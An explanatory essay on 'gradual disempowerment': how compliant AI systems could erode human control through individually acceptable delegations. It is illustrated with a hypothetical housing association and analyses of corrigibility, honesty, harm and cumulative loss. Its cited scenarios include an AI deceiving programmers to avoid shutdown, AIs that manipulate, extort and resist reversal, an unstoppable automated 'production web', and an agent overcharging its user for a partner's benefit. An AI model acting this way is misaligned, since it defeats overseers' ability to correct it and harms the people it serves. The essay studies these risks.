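# Gradual disempowerment through individually acceptable actions by compliant AI systems

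## Compliant AI systems and the gradual loss of human control

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and eventually irreversible loss of people's influence over the systems that shape their lives, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, as artificial intelligence takes over work and decisions that people used to handle. It can happen even if every AI system does what its users ask, tells them the truth about what it did and harms nobody in any single action. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI instead concerns systems that disobey, deceive or attack.

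The director of a hypothetical housing association with forty staff asks an AI system to draft letters to tenants, and the letters are good. A few months later she has it schedule the repair crews, because it already has tenants' reports of leaks. The schedules show which parts run out, so the association lets the system reorder them, at first with a signature for each order and later without one, up to a monthly limit. When a manager retires, the system advises on the applicants because it has more information about the workload than anyone on the panel. In the third year it proposes the budget. The board reads the proposal, asks two questions, gets accurate answers and approves it.

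In each of these steps, a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts) delegates a task or a decision to the system. Somebody requested each step, and each saved time or money. But the board now votes on repair forecasts, supplier prices and staffing needs that all come from the same system, which would also write any alternative budget a member asked for. The association surely didn't lose control when it delegated the letters. The budget seems a more likely point, but the board kept its vote, and the employee who used to prepare the figures by hand had left the year before and not been replaced. It isn't even clear that the association has lost control, since the board could reject the proposal and start again, at some expense.

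That expense will grow with use if Passi (2026) is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the current design of AI agents hinders effective oversight, and that long use of AI also wears down the mental skills an overseer needs. It is a position paper drawing on older work about automation, so it gives a reason to expect the board's control to weaken but doesn't measure how fast.

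### Four requirements, and the assumption that systems meet them

The association's system satisfies four requirements. Corrigibility means it does not resist when the people in charge correct, change or shut it down, and helps them where possible. Honesty means it does not deceive them about the world or its own conduct. Instruction-following means it does what its principal asked for. Harmlessness means none of its actions does harm on its own. A compliant AI system is one that meets all four requirements in every action.

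These four properties can be treated as a minimal standard because a system lacking any one of them would be hazardous by itself, even without cumulative effects. For example, an honest and obliging system that nobody can switch off is hazardous, as is one that anybody can switch off but that gives false reports. The four properties also require little agreement about values. A landlord and a tenants' union can disagree about rents and still agree that the software should not lie to either of them. The properties are also close to what AI vendors already aim for. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes how vendors adjust a general model before sale towards goals such as safety, honesty and the avoidance of harm.

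Compliance is nonetheless an assumption, and deployed systems do not always comply. Park's own experiments, from March 2026, found a mild shortfall. Park gave 20 decisions with two options each to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after alignment training, then tested whether changing the circumstances changed their recommendations. Training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, even when the organisation had a legitimate reason to prefer the other option. The commercial models were at least as rigid, but the cause can only be inferred because their makers do not disclose the training. This rigidity falls short of full compliance because a manager who changes her priorities may keep getting the old advice.

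This is much less serious than sabotage. But any failure of compliance, mild or grave, is poor evidence for gradual disempowerment as discussed here, because the argument is about what would still go wrong if AI systems were compliant. A system that deceives its operators shows that developers have not yet made AI compliant.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, developed the concept of gradual disempowerment as a contrast to abrupt takeover. By it they mean a process in which incremental improvements in AI undermine human influence over the large systems that society depends on, until the loss is effectively irreversible. Their argument comes down to six claims:

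1. Societal systems such as governments and economies at present serve human preferences tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: the deliberate acts by which people direct them, and their need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
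4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems act on one another, so lost influence over the economy, say, makes influence over politics harder to keep.
6. Drift in several systems at once would probably leave people permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died on a particular day.

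The second claim is the distinctive one. People exert explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy. They have implicit influence simply because institutions cannot run without them. In the housing association, the clerk who used to place orders would have questioned a strange one, and the repair crews would have complained or left if the schedule had become absurd, though nobody had designed their jobs as a safeguard. When the system takes over their work, no one loses a vote and the association's constitution stays the same, but a source of pressure on its decisions disappears. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

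None of the six claims requires an AI system to misbehave. One system can find the cheapest boilers and another the best-qualified applicants, each pursuing the local goal that its principal set, while the institution the systems jointly run drifts in a direction none of the principals chose. Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, introduced the idea in a discussion with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, as a claim that holds even if AIs "faithfully follow the instructions and goals of the group that's operating them". A society contains many such groups, and perfect obedience to each of them is not the same as obedience to all of them together. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, with one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

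The third claim is less obvious. Automation clearly removes implicit influence, but it is harder to see why it would weaken explicit influence, since an automated ministry still answers to a minister whom voters can remove. How much influence this gives voters depends on how much of the ministry's work the minister actually controls.

### The right to decide and control over what is decided

Long before AI systems could draft a budget, the economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may heavily influence the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

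Their model has a principal and a subordinate who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at the start. In simplified notation, the principal learns the payoffs with probability *p*, in which case she picks the project that is best for her and gains *B*. If she learns nothing, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal. He has an informed proposal with probability *q*, and it is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far his preferred project serves her interests. Before subtracting the cost of her own enquiries, she can therefore expect

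*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*.

She holds formal authority throughout. But with probability (1 − *p*)*q* she is uninformed and he is not, and then real authority is his.

The formula implies that being fully informed, rather than knowing nothing, is worth *B*(1 − *qα*) to the principal. With a middling subordinate, for whom *q* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.6, that is 70 per cent of *B*, so the principal has good reason to investigate for herself. If both numbers are 0.95, it falls to about 10 per cent. More capable AI raises *q*, and better compliance should raise *α*, so the qualities that make a system safe to use also give its principal less reason to check its work, and real authority shifts to the system as a result.

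That loss matters little in any one decision. If *α* is 0.95, a principal who accepts an informed proposal unread loses on average a twentieth of what the best project would have brought her. In the model, she can also always take back real authority by informing herself and overruling the proposal. The loss becomes worrying if it gets harder over time for her to become informed, a change the 1997 model leaves out. If Passi is right about the decay of overseers' skills, it gets harder with every year of approving proposals unread. Aghion and Tirole do show that a principal loses effective control when she has too many activities to supervise or must decide in a hurry. A manager whose AI systems bring her ten times as many proposals is likely to be in both positions.

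Their subordinate is a person who cares about perks and a career. A compliant AI system has no such private interests, so if its proposals miss what the principal wants, the more likely reason is that nobody told it. Park applies the distinction to AI and emphasises that a system which supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park also points out that a vendor has already set the limits within which the system makes its recommendations, and that the organisation using it cannot renegotiate them. Some of the authority that the housing association's board loses may therefore pass to people at a software company, in which case humanity has not yet lost it.

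### Whether AI systems gain what people lose

Disempowerment is relative when people lose the ability to steer what happens but still live well, and absolute when they can no longer secure even basic needs. If a housing association's board approves whatever it receives, but the tenants are warm and the staff are well paid, the board has suffered at most relative disempowerment.

Neither kind follows simply from AI systems becoming powerful. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows that the argument that one party's gain in power is another's loss conflates two senses of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do. When such power is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination, one side's gain is the other's loss. But both sides can gain power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more,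 and the patients can do more too. The usual predictions about AI concern power to do things, so they imply nothing about people's power without a further premise.

Bales looks for that premise in how AI systems acquire power and what they use it for. They might take scarce resources that people need, which could lead to incapacitation, his term for people losing the capacity to build a good life for themselves. Or they might come to determine the course of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is close to absolute disempowerment and disenfranchisement is close to relative disempowerment, though he can imagine a disenfranchised humanity that runs the Earth well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy.

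For relative disempowerment, what matters is whether people can still change an outcome when they want a different one. The share of decisions they make is a crude measure of this, so the missing premise isn't supplied just by AI systems making a growing share of a society's decisions. A board that finally understands its repair backlog, thanks to the system, may steer the association better than it did when it made every decision itself, half of them without the information it needed.

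Most of Bales's paper assumes AI systems that seek power and care nothing for human flourishing. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions of this sort, in particular that some systems have goals of enormous scope. In his notes, he allows that many systems with modest goals might cumulatively incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to, but he sets that possibility aside because it needs its own paper. This section concerns that possibility, so neither his scepticism about takeover nor his qualified support applies here.

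### Other routes to losing control

Bales uses the word "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. He mentions two other routes but does not examine them. In one, a group of people uses AI to seize power from everyone else. In the other, AI is used so widely that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or shape. This second route most resembles the housing association's problem, on a larger scale. By contrast, after a human power grab some people are still in control, so an electorate would know whom to overthrow, even if it might not consider this an improvement.

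Misuse also differs in who is accountable and what they intended, which Critch and Russell (2023) use in *TASRA* to classify harms to whole societies. Their classification runs from weaponisation by criminals or states, where somebody means to do harm, to diffusion of responsibility, where no single group is accountable for the outcome. Their real-world example of diffusion is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage, which was much easier than it would be after a slow drift because the crash was sudden and visible.

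### How the idea developed

The idea predates its name, but the earlier versions all include something that the assumption of compliance rules out. *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world "going out with a whimper". In his account, machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as reported crime or profit, and bad at pursuing the things those measures stand for. Optimisation for the measures gradually outcompetes human reasoning about the future, and there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Later literature keeps this last feature but not the behaviour of the systems. Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want, and in his story profit-seeking eventually leads to manipulation, extortion and theft.

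In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway state would not last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo things would go on to lose nearly everything. The objection applies more strongly to compliant systems, which would help undo the damage if anyone asked.

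In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and said that eventually nobody would be able to reverse the change. Part of his reason was that the AI systems would not want people to try and could collectively stop them, which corrigible systems would not do.

Critch and Russell tell a story that starts much like the housing association's. Companies buy "management assistant" software, managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and firms that keep people in the process fall behind on price. Average quality of life improves in almost every country, and most of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Fully automated companies then come to prefer trading with one another, because they are faster, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Boards of directors can no longer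 tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. In the end the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people cannot stop them, so disempowerment that began as relative has become absolute. Every step in the first half of the story is compatible with compliance, but a company that is exhausting the water supply and cannot be stopped has failed on both harmlessness and corrigibility.

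Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gave a general account of how existential catastrophe could come about gradually. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She was arguing against the habit of defining existential catastrophe as a decisive event. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, had expressly excluded "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs no trigger or collapse, and could happen while the economy is booming. A larger difference is that the disruptions Kasirzadeh describes, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination and mass surveillance, are each already harms that a regulator could object to when they occur. Gradual disempowerment through compliant systems is an accumulation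 of letters, schedules, orders, hiring advice and budgets, each of which a regulator would approve if they inspected it on its own.

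## What each of the four requirements checks in a single action

An inspector at the housing association could check any single action by its AI system, such as an order for forty boiler valves, against the four requirements. That order would pass, and so would the one before it. Each requirement compares an action with something specific: a command to stop, a belief, a request, or what would have happened without the action. None of the four checks how much control the board has over the association.

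### Corrigibility and the off switch

Much later work starts from the definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, correction and shutdown, and it does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates other systems, which must be corrigible too.

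For the case of a shutdown button, they turned this into five conditions on the system's utility function, the score that it tries to make as high as possible:

1. Once someone presses the button, the system scores best by shutting down.
2. It gains nothing by preventing the press.
3. It gains nothing by causing the press.
4. It has reason to build other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands.
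5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose a system scores 10 for finishing the job and 2 for shutting down on command, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the system behaves normally, its expected score is 6. If it can mislead the programmers, cutting the chance of a press to 10 per cent but losing 1 point from its job score, its expected score rises to 8.3, so it does better by deceiving them. Raising the shutdown score to 20 reverses the problem. Normal behaviour now has an expected score of 15, but the system can expect 18.9 if it alarms the programmers enough to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, again losing 1 point from its job score. If both scores are 10, the system gains nothing by influencing the button either way, but balancing the scores doesn't satisfy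 all five conditions in general. Soares and colleagues called the problem wide open, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still listed it as open ten years later, so assuming compliance means assuming that somebody has solved it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reached similar behaviour by making the machine unsure of what people want. In their model a robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount *U* to a human. She knows *U*, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait, in which case she either lets it proceed or switches it off. Its aim is to do as well by her as it can. Its incentive to wait is

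Δ = E[*π*(*U*)·*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for the average and *π*(*U*) is the probability that she approves an action worth *U*. If she is rational, she approves good actions and blocks bad ones, and Δ is never negative. Take an action with an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because she blocks the bad case, so Δ is 4 and the robot has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone.

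But if the association's board takes her place in the year when it approves whatever it receives, *π* is 1 for good and bad proposals alike, waiting is worth 4, and Δ is zero. The switch still works and a corrigible system still waits, but waiting no longer improves anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge how much their result depends on the human choosing well. They say, for example, that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

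A principal can also have a good reason to give up her chance to intervene. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows which of two operating systems she has, and her assistant knows which one the deletion code was written for. Code that matches earns 3 or 5 points, while a mismatch loses 1 point, or 5 if it crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks first, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs the older, less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the newer code, they average 1.75. An assistant that did this without permission would not be corrigible, but the user can do the same calculation and grant permission in advance, much as the association did when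 it stopped requiring a signature for each order of parts.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, name three conditions for a human to be in control in the shutdown case. The system is obedient if it shuts down whenever the human requests it. The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it. The system is cautious if she can always shut it down without ending up, on average, below a neutral level of utility. They added caution because an obedient system with a vigilant user can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that she leaves it running for the sound reason that stopping it would do more harm.

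The association's system became indispensable, without aiming to, when the employee who prepared the figures by hand left. An inspector checking a single order for corrigibility would test whether the system stops on command, and perhaps whether it had interfered with the command. The inspector would not check how disruptive it would be to stop the system, or how likely anyone on the board would be to recognise when to stop it.

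### Honesty and the questions nobody asks

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. The system doesn't have to assert everything it believes, so one that never asserts anything meets the definition trivially. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, but notes that the idea has no operational meaning where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. So even this narrow check may require looking inside the system.

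A speaker can deceive someone using only true statements, by choosing ones that mislead. A ban on deception must therefore include part of what Evans and colleagues call broad truthfulness, which excludes misleading with the truth and also includes being clear, informative and mostly cooperative in conversation. They would like AI systems to have all these qualities, but they doubt that anyone could write a precise standard for them. They recommend requiring systems to avoid falsehoods that they could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. This standard should almost never oblige a system to disclose any particular information, since it can always stay silent.

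A system can avoid misleading people without keeping them informed. Suppose the association's director asks for a monthly report on parts orders. The first report lists 52 orders, all signed by a staff member. The twentieth lists 60, of which four are signed. Every figure is correct, and the system hasn't arranged them to hide anything. Nobody has seen a graph of signatures over time, because nobody asked for one. If a human clerk had filed the same twenty reports, most people would consider the clerk conscientious, perhaps a little unimaginative, but certainly not a liar.

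Honesty prevents the system from falsely reassuring the director when she asks how many decisions her staff still make. It also makes follow-up questions useful. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading, and a compliant system would answer that honestly too. But the director has to suspect a problem before she asks, and an honest system that volunteers nothing gives her little reason to suspect one.

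Dividing the work among several systems makes this harder. Evans and colleagues compare a network of AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something her colleagues know is false, so the company has lied even though she hasn't. The association's problem could be milder and just as hard to catch. One system keeps the orders, another keeps the rota, and a third writes the budget from what the first two send it. Each states only what it believes, and perhaps none has any belief about how much the staff still decide.

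### Following instructions, and the people outside them

Riedl and Desai (2025) write in *AI Agents and the Law* that developers of language models have largely settled on three criteria: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness, the closest of the three to instruction-following, means clearly attempting to perform the task or answer the question as concisely and efficiently as possible.

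That wording leaves open what the task is, since no instruction covers everything. Riedl and Desai fill the gap with the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has implied authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" is necessary for the task. If the principal wants a document delivered overnight by 10 a.m. for at most $100, the agent may reasonably pick a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with a poor recent record. A $150 courier would exceed the agent's authority. An AI system's action passes the corresponding check if the principal asked for it or would recognise it as part of what she asked for. They cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, a purchase that would probably fail this check.

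A request for the best applicant by Friday easily passes the instruction-following check. The director could also ask for someone able to run the repairs if the system were down for a month, and a compliant system would look for that person. She doesn't ask, although in three years she may wish she had. Instruction-following serves the aims the principal has when she gives the instruction, and with a Friday deadline those are mostly short-term. The check doesn't cover whether they fit what she will want in three years.

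People who are affected by the instruction but had no part in giving it are also missing. Riedl and Desai observe that computer science usually conceives of an agent in terms of two parties, the agent and whoever supplies its objective, while the law has always had to deal with third parties as well. For example, reservation bots book restaurant tables for people who resell the bookings. Diners pay more, and the restaurant bears the loss when nobody turns up, yet the bots may follow their instructions faultlessly. The association's unsuccessful applicants, its suppliers and even its tenants are in a similar position, and any protection they have must come from the requirement of harmlessness.

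### Harm compared with what

On the counterfactual definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. This covers much more than the industry criterion that Riedl and Desai report, under which a system should avoid offensive or discriminatory output, refuse dangerous tasks, and take care with sensitive information and consequential advice. That criterion is meant for things like bomb-making instructions and doesn't apply to an order for boiler valves. The counterfactual test does apply to the order, but its result depends on the baseline, which is the situation that "without it" refers to.

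Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. She is better off than if she had bought nothing, but $25 worse off than if the agent had been loyal to her. The law of agency compares her outcome with what a loyal agent would have done, so it counts the $25 as a harm, even though she got what she asked for within her limit and may never find out about the loss.

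The baseline can also move when a system has been in place for years. Carey and Everitt's formal work includes a comparison close to a harm test, in which a system "weakly outperforms shutdown" if the human can expect to do at least as well with it running as with it shut down. On such a scale, the association might score 100 with the system and 95 without it in the first year, since the staff could take the work back within a week. In the third year, it might score 102 with the system and 60 without it. The system's contribution relative to shutdown has risen from 5 to 42, but the association is only 2 points better off. The other 35 points of the increase come from the decline in what its people can do alone. A harm test with shutdown as its baseline therefore becomes easier to pass as dependence grows. Comparing 60 with the original 95 would reveal the loss, but that comparison covers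 three years rather than any one action.

The result is similar if the baseline is what other people would have done. If the board had refused to automate its ordering, its managing agents might have automated it the following spring with a rival product. If they would have, the system's action made no difference to anyone and so harmed no one.

The test also depends on whose losses count. When the system moves the valve order to a cheaper supplier, the old supplier is worse off than it would have been otherwise. If that counts as harm, so does nearly every purchase, and the system is useless, so any workable standard has to exclude ordinary competitive losses. It is then hard to count the replacement of the clerk who used to place the orders as a harm, since she has moved to another job at the same pay and is fine by most measures of welfare. The association has lost the informal check she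 provided, but one more automatic order for valves leaves no tenant measurably worse off.

Counting lost influence as a harm in its own right seems a reasonable amendment, but a single order removes so little influence that it would fall below almost any threshold.

### A broader corrigibility, for one principal

This may show only that the inspector reads the requirements too narrowly. Corrigibility in particular has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a system doesn't interfere when people try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (2025), a reference entry on the forum site GreaterWrong, treats this as the basic definition and mentions a stronger form in which the system actively helps, for instance by rebuilding a shutdown button that someone has destroyed.

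Christiano's 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word in the broadest sense he can. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, acquire resources and "remain in effective control of them", and ensure that his AI systems continue to do all this. Such a system would be unlikely to send twenty monthly reports without mentioning the signatures. Some participants in online debates about gradual disempowerment go further, using a different sense of corrigibility. They hold that disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem proper corrigibility would solve, because a corrigible system is best understood as an extension of its user. On this view, the system is more like sharper eyesight than a hired expert, and using it increases the user's power.

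For a single principal who wants to stay in control, this is largely right. A broadly corrigible system could add a page to the budget on the three assumptions that matter most. It could warn the board that the last person able to prepare the figures by hand is about to leave, and propose that the staff schedule the repairs themselves for one week a year. Such a system is compatible with the earlier argument, and a board that had one would be far better off than the board in the story.

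Some of this depends on the board. Christiano's proposal relies on "act-based" agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that the system be corrigible. If people are on average unhappy with how corrigible such a system is, he argues, it has by construction misjudged their preferences. By the same reasoning, if a board is happy to approve the budget without reading it, a system that lets it do so has judged its preferences correctly. He also argues that corrigible systems will tend to correct errors in their own values and in those of their successors, so developers can aim for a "broad basin" rather than a narrow target. This addresses drift in the systems' values, but in the housing association the people's preferences have drifted, and the system acts on those preferences.

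A developer could try to remove this dependence by adding Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, with the neutral level set at the association's position before it delegated anything. A system under that constraint could not become indispensable, because shutting it down must never leave the association worse off than it was at the start. Around the second year, it would have had to stop or insist on keeping a trained person in the job. This is the most promising version of the objection. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that caution and vigilance are both defined in terms of the human's true utility function, and a developer who knew that function would have little need for the human's instructions. They suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects as possible substitutes.

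The broad sense can also conflict with the narrow one. Under Soares and colleagues' third condition, the system must have no incentive to get its own button pressed, and the GreaterWrong entry leaves active assistance out of its basic definition partly because people might not want an AI trying to help them shut it down. Yet a warning that the board relies on the system too much is an argument for switching it off. The two senses can be reconciled in principle, because an honest warning need not come from a desire to be switched off, but the designer has to decide where to separate warning from seeking shutdown. There is also a technical difficulty, since *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that "myopic" goals, which concern the state of the world at most one step ahead, are often corrigible but reduce performance somewhat. A system with such a goal would be easy to correct but poorly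 suited to caring about what the staff will be able to do in three years.

It is also unclear who the single principal is. The director gives most of the instructions, the board holds the formal authority, and the association exists for its tenants. A system that kept the director informed and in effective control might strengthen her against the board.

### Millions of principals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the two players in their game could, at the most extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems combined. The game's reassuring result, that the machine has reason to leave the human's off switch alone, does not directly extend to that case. It requires a human who chooses, at least approximately, according to a utility function, and the human race has no common utility function and no agreed way of pressing the button. The paper leaves even the addition of a second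 human to future work.

Suppose that two hundred housing associations in a region each have a broadly corrigible system. Every board wants the region to keep enough people who understand repairs to train the next generation and to recognise when a software vendor's claims are wrong, but would prefer the other 199 to pay for them. Each system can explain this to its board accurately and in good time, and the board may still conclude, correctly from its own point of view, that it should cut its repairs post. No board can fix this by giving its own system better instructions, because those instructions don't bind the other systems.

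Defenders of corrigibility have a good reply, which is that a corrigible system can compete as hard as any other while leaving its principal the final say over what to do with the proceeds. If so, staying in control puts her at very little disadvantage, and people who want to keep their power will keep it without any agreement among themselves. For example, shareholders will vote against arrangements that cut them out, and their AI systems will identify those arrangements for them. If alignment really is solved, it seems unlikely to me that competition would cause every human being to lose control.

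 The argument is much weaker for people whose influence never came from assets.

The clerk at the association had some say because the association needed her work. A corrigible system of her own would give her excellent advice, but it would not make her employer need her again. If shareholders and officials keep control while most people lose what influence they had, most people have been disempowered even though humanity as a whole has not. A purer corrigibility could make this worse. In an interview with Wiblin, Max Harms sets out a research agenda in which an AI system's sole objective is deference to human control, with no harmlessness goals or moral values. Such a system might be the ideal extension of its user, but everyone else would have only the user's goodwill to rely on.

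The two hundred boards could still make an agreement, and their systems could help them draft and monitor it. But commenters on Christiano's essay note that if people can always override their AI systems, no system can make a commitment more trustworthy than the person behind it. A "treaty AI" that enforced an agreement between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them. One commenter suggests that it might be corrigible by a judiciary, but then somebody has to construct the judiciary. The same commenter treats binding agreements and delegation to AI as separate problems. If the boards can bind themselves by other means, such as a contract or statute, each can then have a corrigible system carry out its side of the agreement.

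That separation seems right, and it means that corrigibility leaves the problem of agreement about as hard as it was. Better advice may make agreements easier to reach, because each board would see sooner what it stands to lose. It may also make them harder to reach, because each board would have a very capable assistant looking for terms that favour it and ways to avoid the terms it dislikes. The case for relying on corrigibility alone depends on which effect would be larger, and that is an empirical question.

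## How acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result

Suppose the inspector has checked a hundred delegations at the housing association, one by one, and approved them all. These approvals don't show that the association's present position is acceptable, because actions that are each acceptable can have an unacceptable combined result.

That inference is sometimes sound. Let *V*(0) stand for the value of the association's position before it delegated anything, on a scale that counts everything that matters, and *V*(*n*) for its value after the *n*th delegation. The total change is the sum of the changes at each step:

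*V*(100) − *V*(0) = [*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(100) − *V*(99)].

If no step lowers the value, the whole series can't lower it either. Anyone who thinks acceptable delegations can end badly has to explain where this reasoning fails. Pointing out that small things add up isn't enough, because small gains add up too.

The reasoning holds only if the inspector rejects every loss, however small, and counts the losses of everyone affected. She must also judge the delegations one at a time, each after the previous one has taken effect, and there must be a single scale that ranks all the positions consistently. Checking single actions against the four requirements guarantees none of these conditions, and the reasoning can fail if any of them is missing.

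### Three per cent at a time

In this example, the association would at first be certain to succeed if it tried to take its work back from the system. Each delegation reduces the chance of success by 3 per cent of its current value, because somebody forgets how to do a job or a supplier gets out of the habit of dealing with people. The inspector approves any delegation that reduces the current chance by less than 5 per cent. This allowance seems sensible, since an inspector who tolerated no loss would have had to forbid the letters to tenants. The inspector therefore approves all hundred delegations, which together reduce the chance of success to 0.97^100, or just under 5 per cent.

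| Delegation | Chance of taking control back afterwards | Loss at this step, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| 10th | 73.7% | 2.3 |
| 22nd | 51.2% | 1.6 |
| 23rd | 49.6% | 1.5 |
| 50th | 21.8% | 0.7 |
| 100th | 4.8% | 0.1 |

The inspector applied her rule correctly every time, but she compared each new position with the one just before it, which earlier delegations had already lowered.

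A different allowance wouldn't help much. Every delegation removes the same proportion of the association's remaining control, so the inspector would refuse the first delegation under an allowance of 2 per cent and none under an allowance of 4 per cent. An allowance in percentage points would be even odder. If she refused any loss above 2 points, she would refuse the early delegations, when the association has plenty of control to spare, but would approve every delegation after the fourteenth if the association got that far.

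A limit measured from the starting level does work. If the chance may never fall below half its original level, the twenty-third delegation breaks the limit, even though it is no worse than the twenty-second and may involve something as trivial as the staff newsletter. The inspector can reject it only because she has a record of the previous twenty-two, so she is judging their combined effect rather than a single action.

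The 3 per cent figure is invented, and the most questionable assumption behind it is that every delegation causes a loss. Some delegations would make it easier to take control back. A system that documents how it schedules repairs may leave the job easier to resume than when only one manager knew the method. If losses of 3 per cent alternated with gains of 3 per cent, the association would still have about a 96 per cent chance of taking control back after a hundred delegations. The argument therefore holds only if most delegations make control harder to take back. There is some reason to expect this, because the association usually delegates a job to stop paying somebody to do it, and so loses that person's skill. How far this holds across an economy is an empirical question.

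A puzzle invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests that tolerating small losses may not be the whole trouble, because a series of steps may be unsafe even if every step is an improvement. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he decides whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he prefers to take the money. At the top setting he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would rather be back at 0 with nothing.

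The self-torturer, as Quinn called him, prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These preferences form a loop, so no consistent scale *V* can represent them, and the proof that a series of improvements is an improvement doesn't apply to him. A board that compares its position each year only with the year before could be in a similar situation, because it sees the money it has saved but notices no difference in its control over the budget.

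Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* discusses an objection from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who question whether the self-torturer's steps are really improvements. Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine that he describes his pain many times at each setting. He might call it "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time at one setting and 4 per cent at the next. Since the lowest and highest settings clearly feel different, some neighbouring settings must differ in this way. On this view, he has overlooked that he should expect slightly more pain as he moves up, and he should stop when the extra money no longer makes up for it. Similarly, a housing association's loss of control might show up in how often practice takeovers succeed, even if nobody can feel it from month to month.

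Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle remains even when the person knows the harms exactly. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. A smoker may believe that no amount of smoking is worth an early death, yet always find the next cigarette worth its tiny risk, because the choice is the same each time. The association's 3 per cent can likewise be understood as the risk, at each delegation, of losing something irreplaceable. Until that loss occurs, the board faces the same choice every time, so its reason for accepting the first delegation is just as good a reason for accepting the hundredth.

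Their own solution relies on what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. They argue that the ordinary principle of taking the means to one's ends is enough to solve the puzzle when applied to such projects. Staying in control of an organisation seems to be such a project. No single delegation ends it, but a board that accepts every delegation has failed at it.

### A hundred small losses to other people

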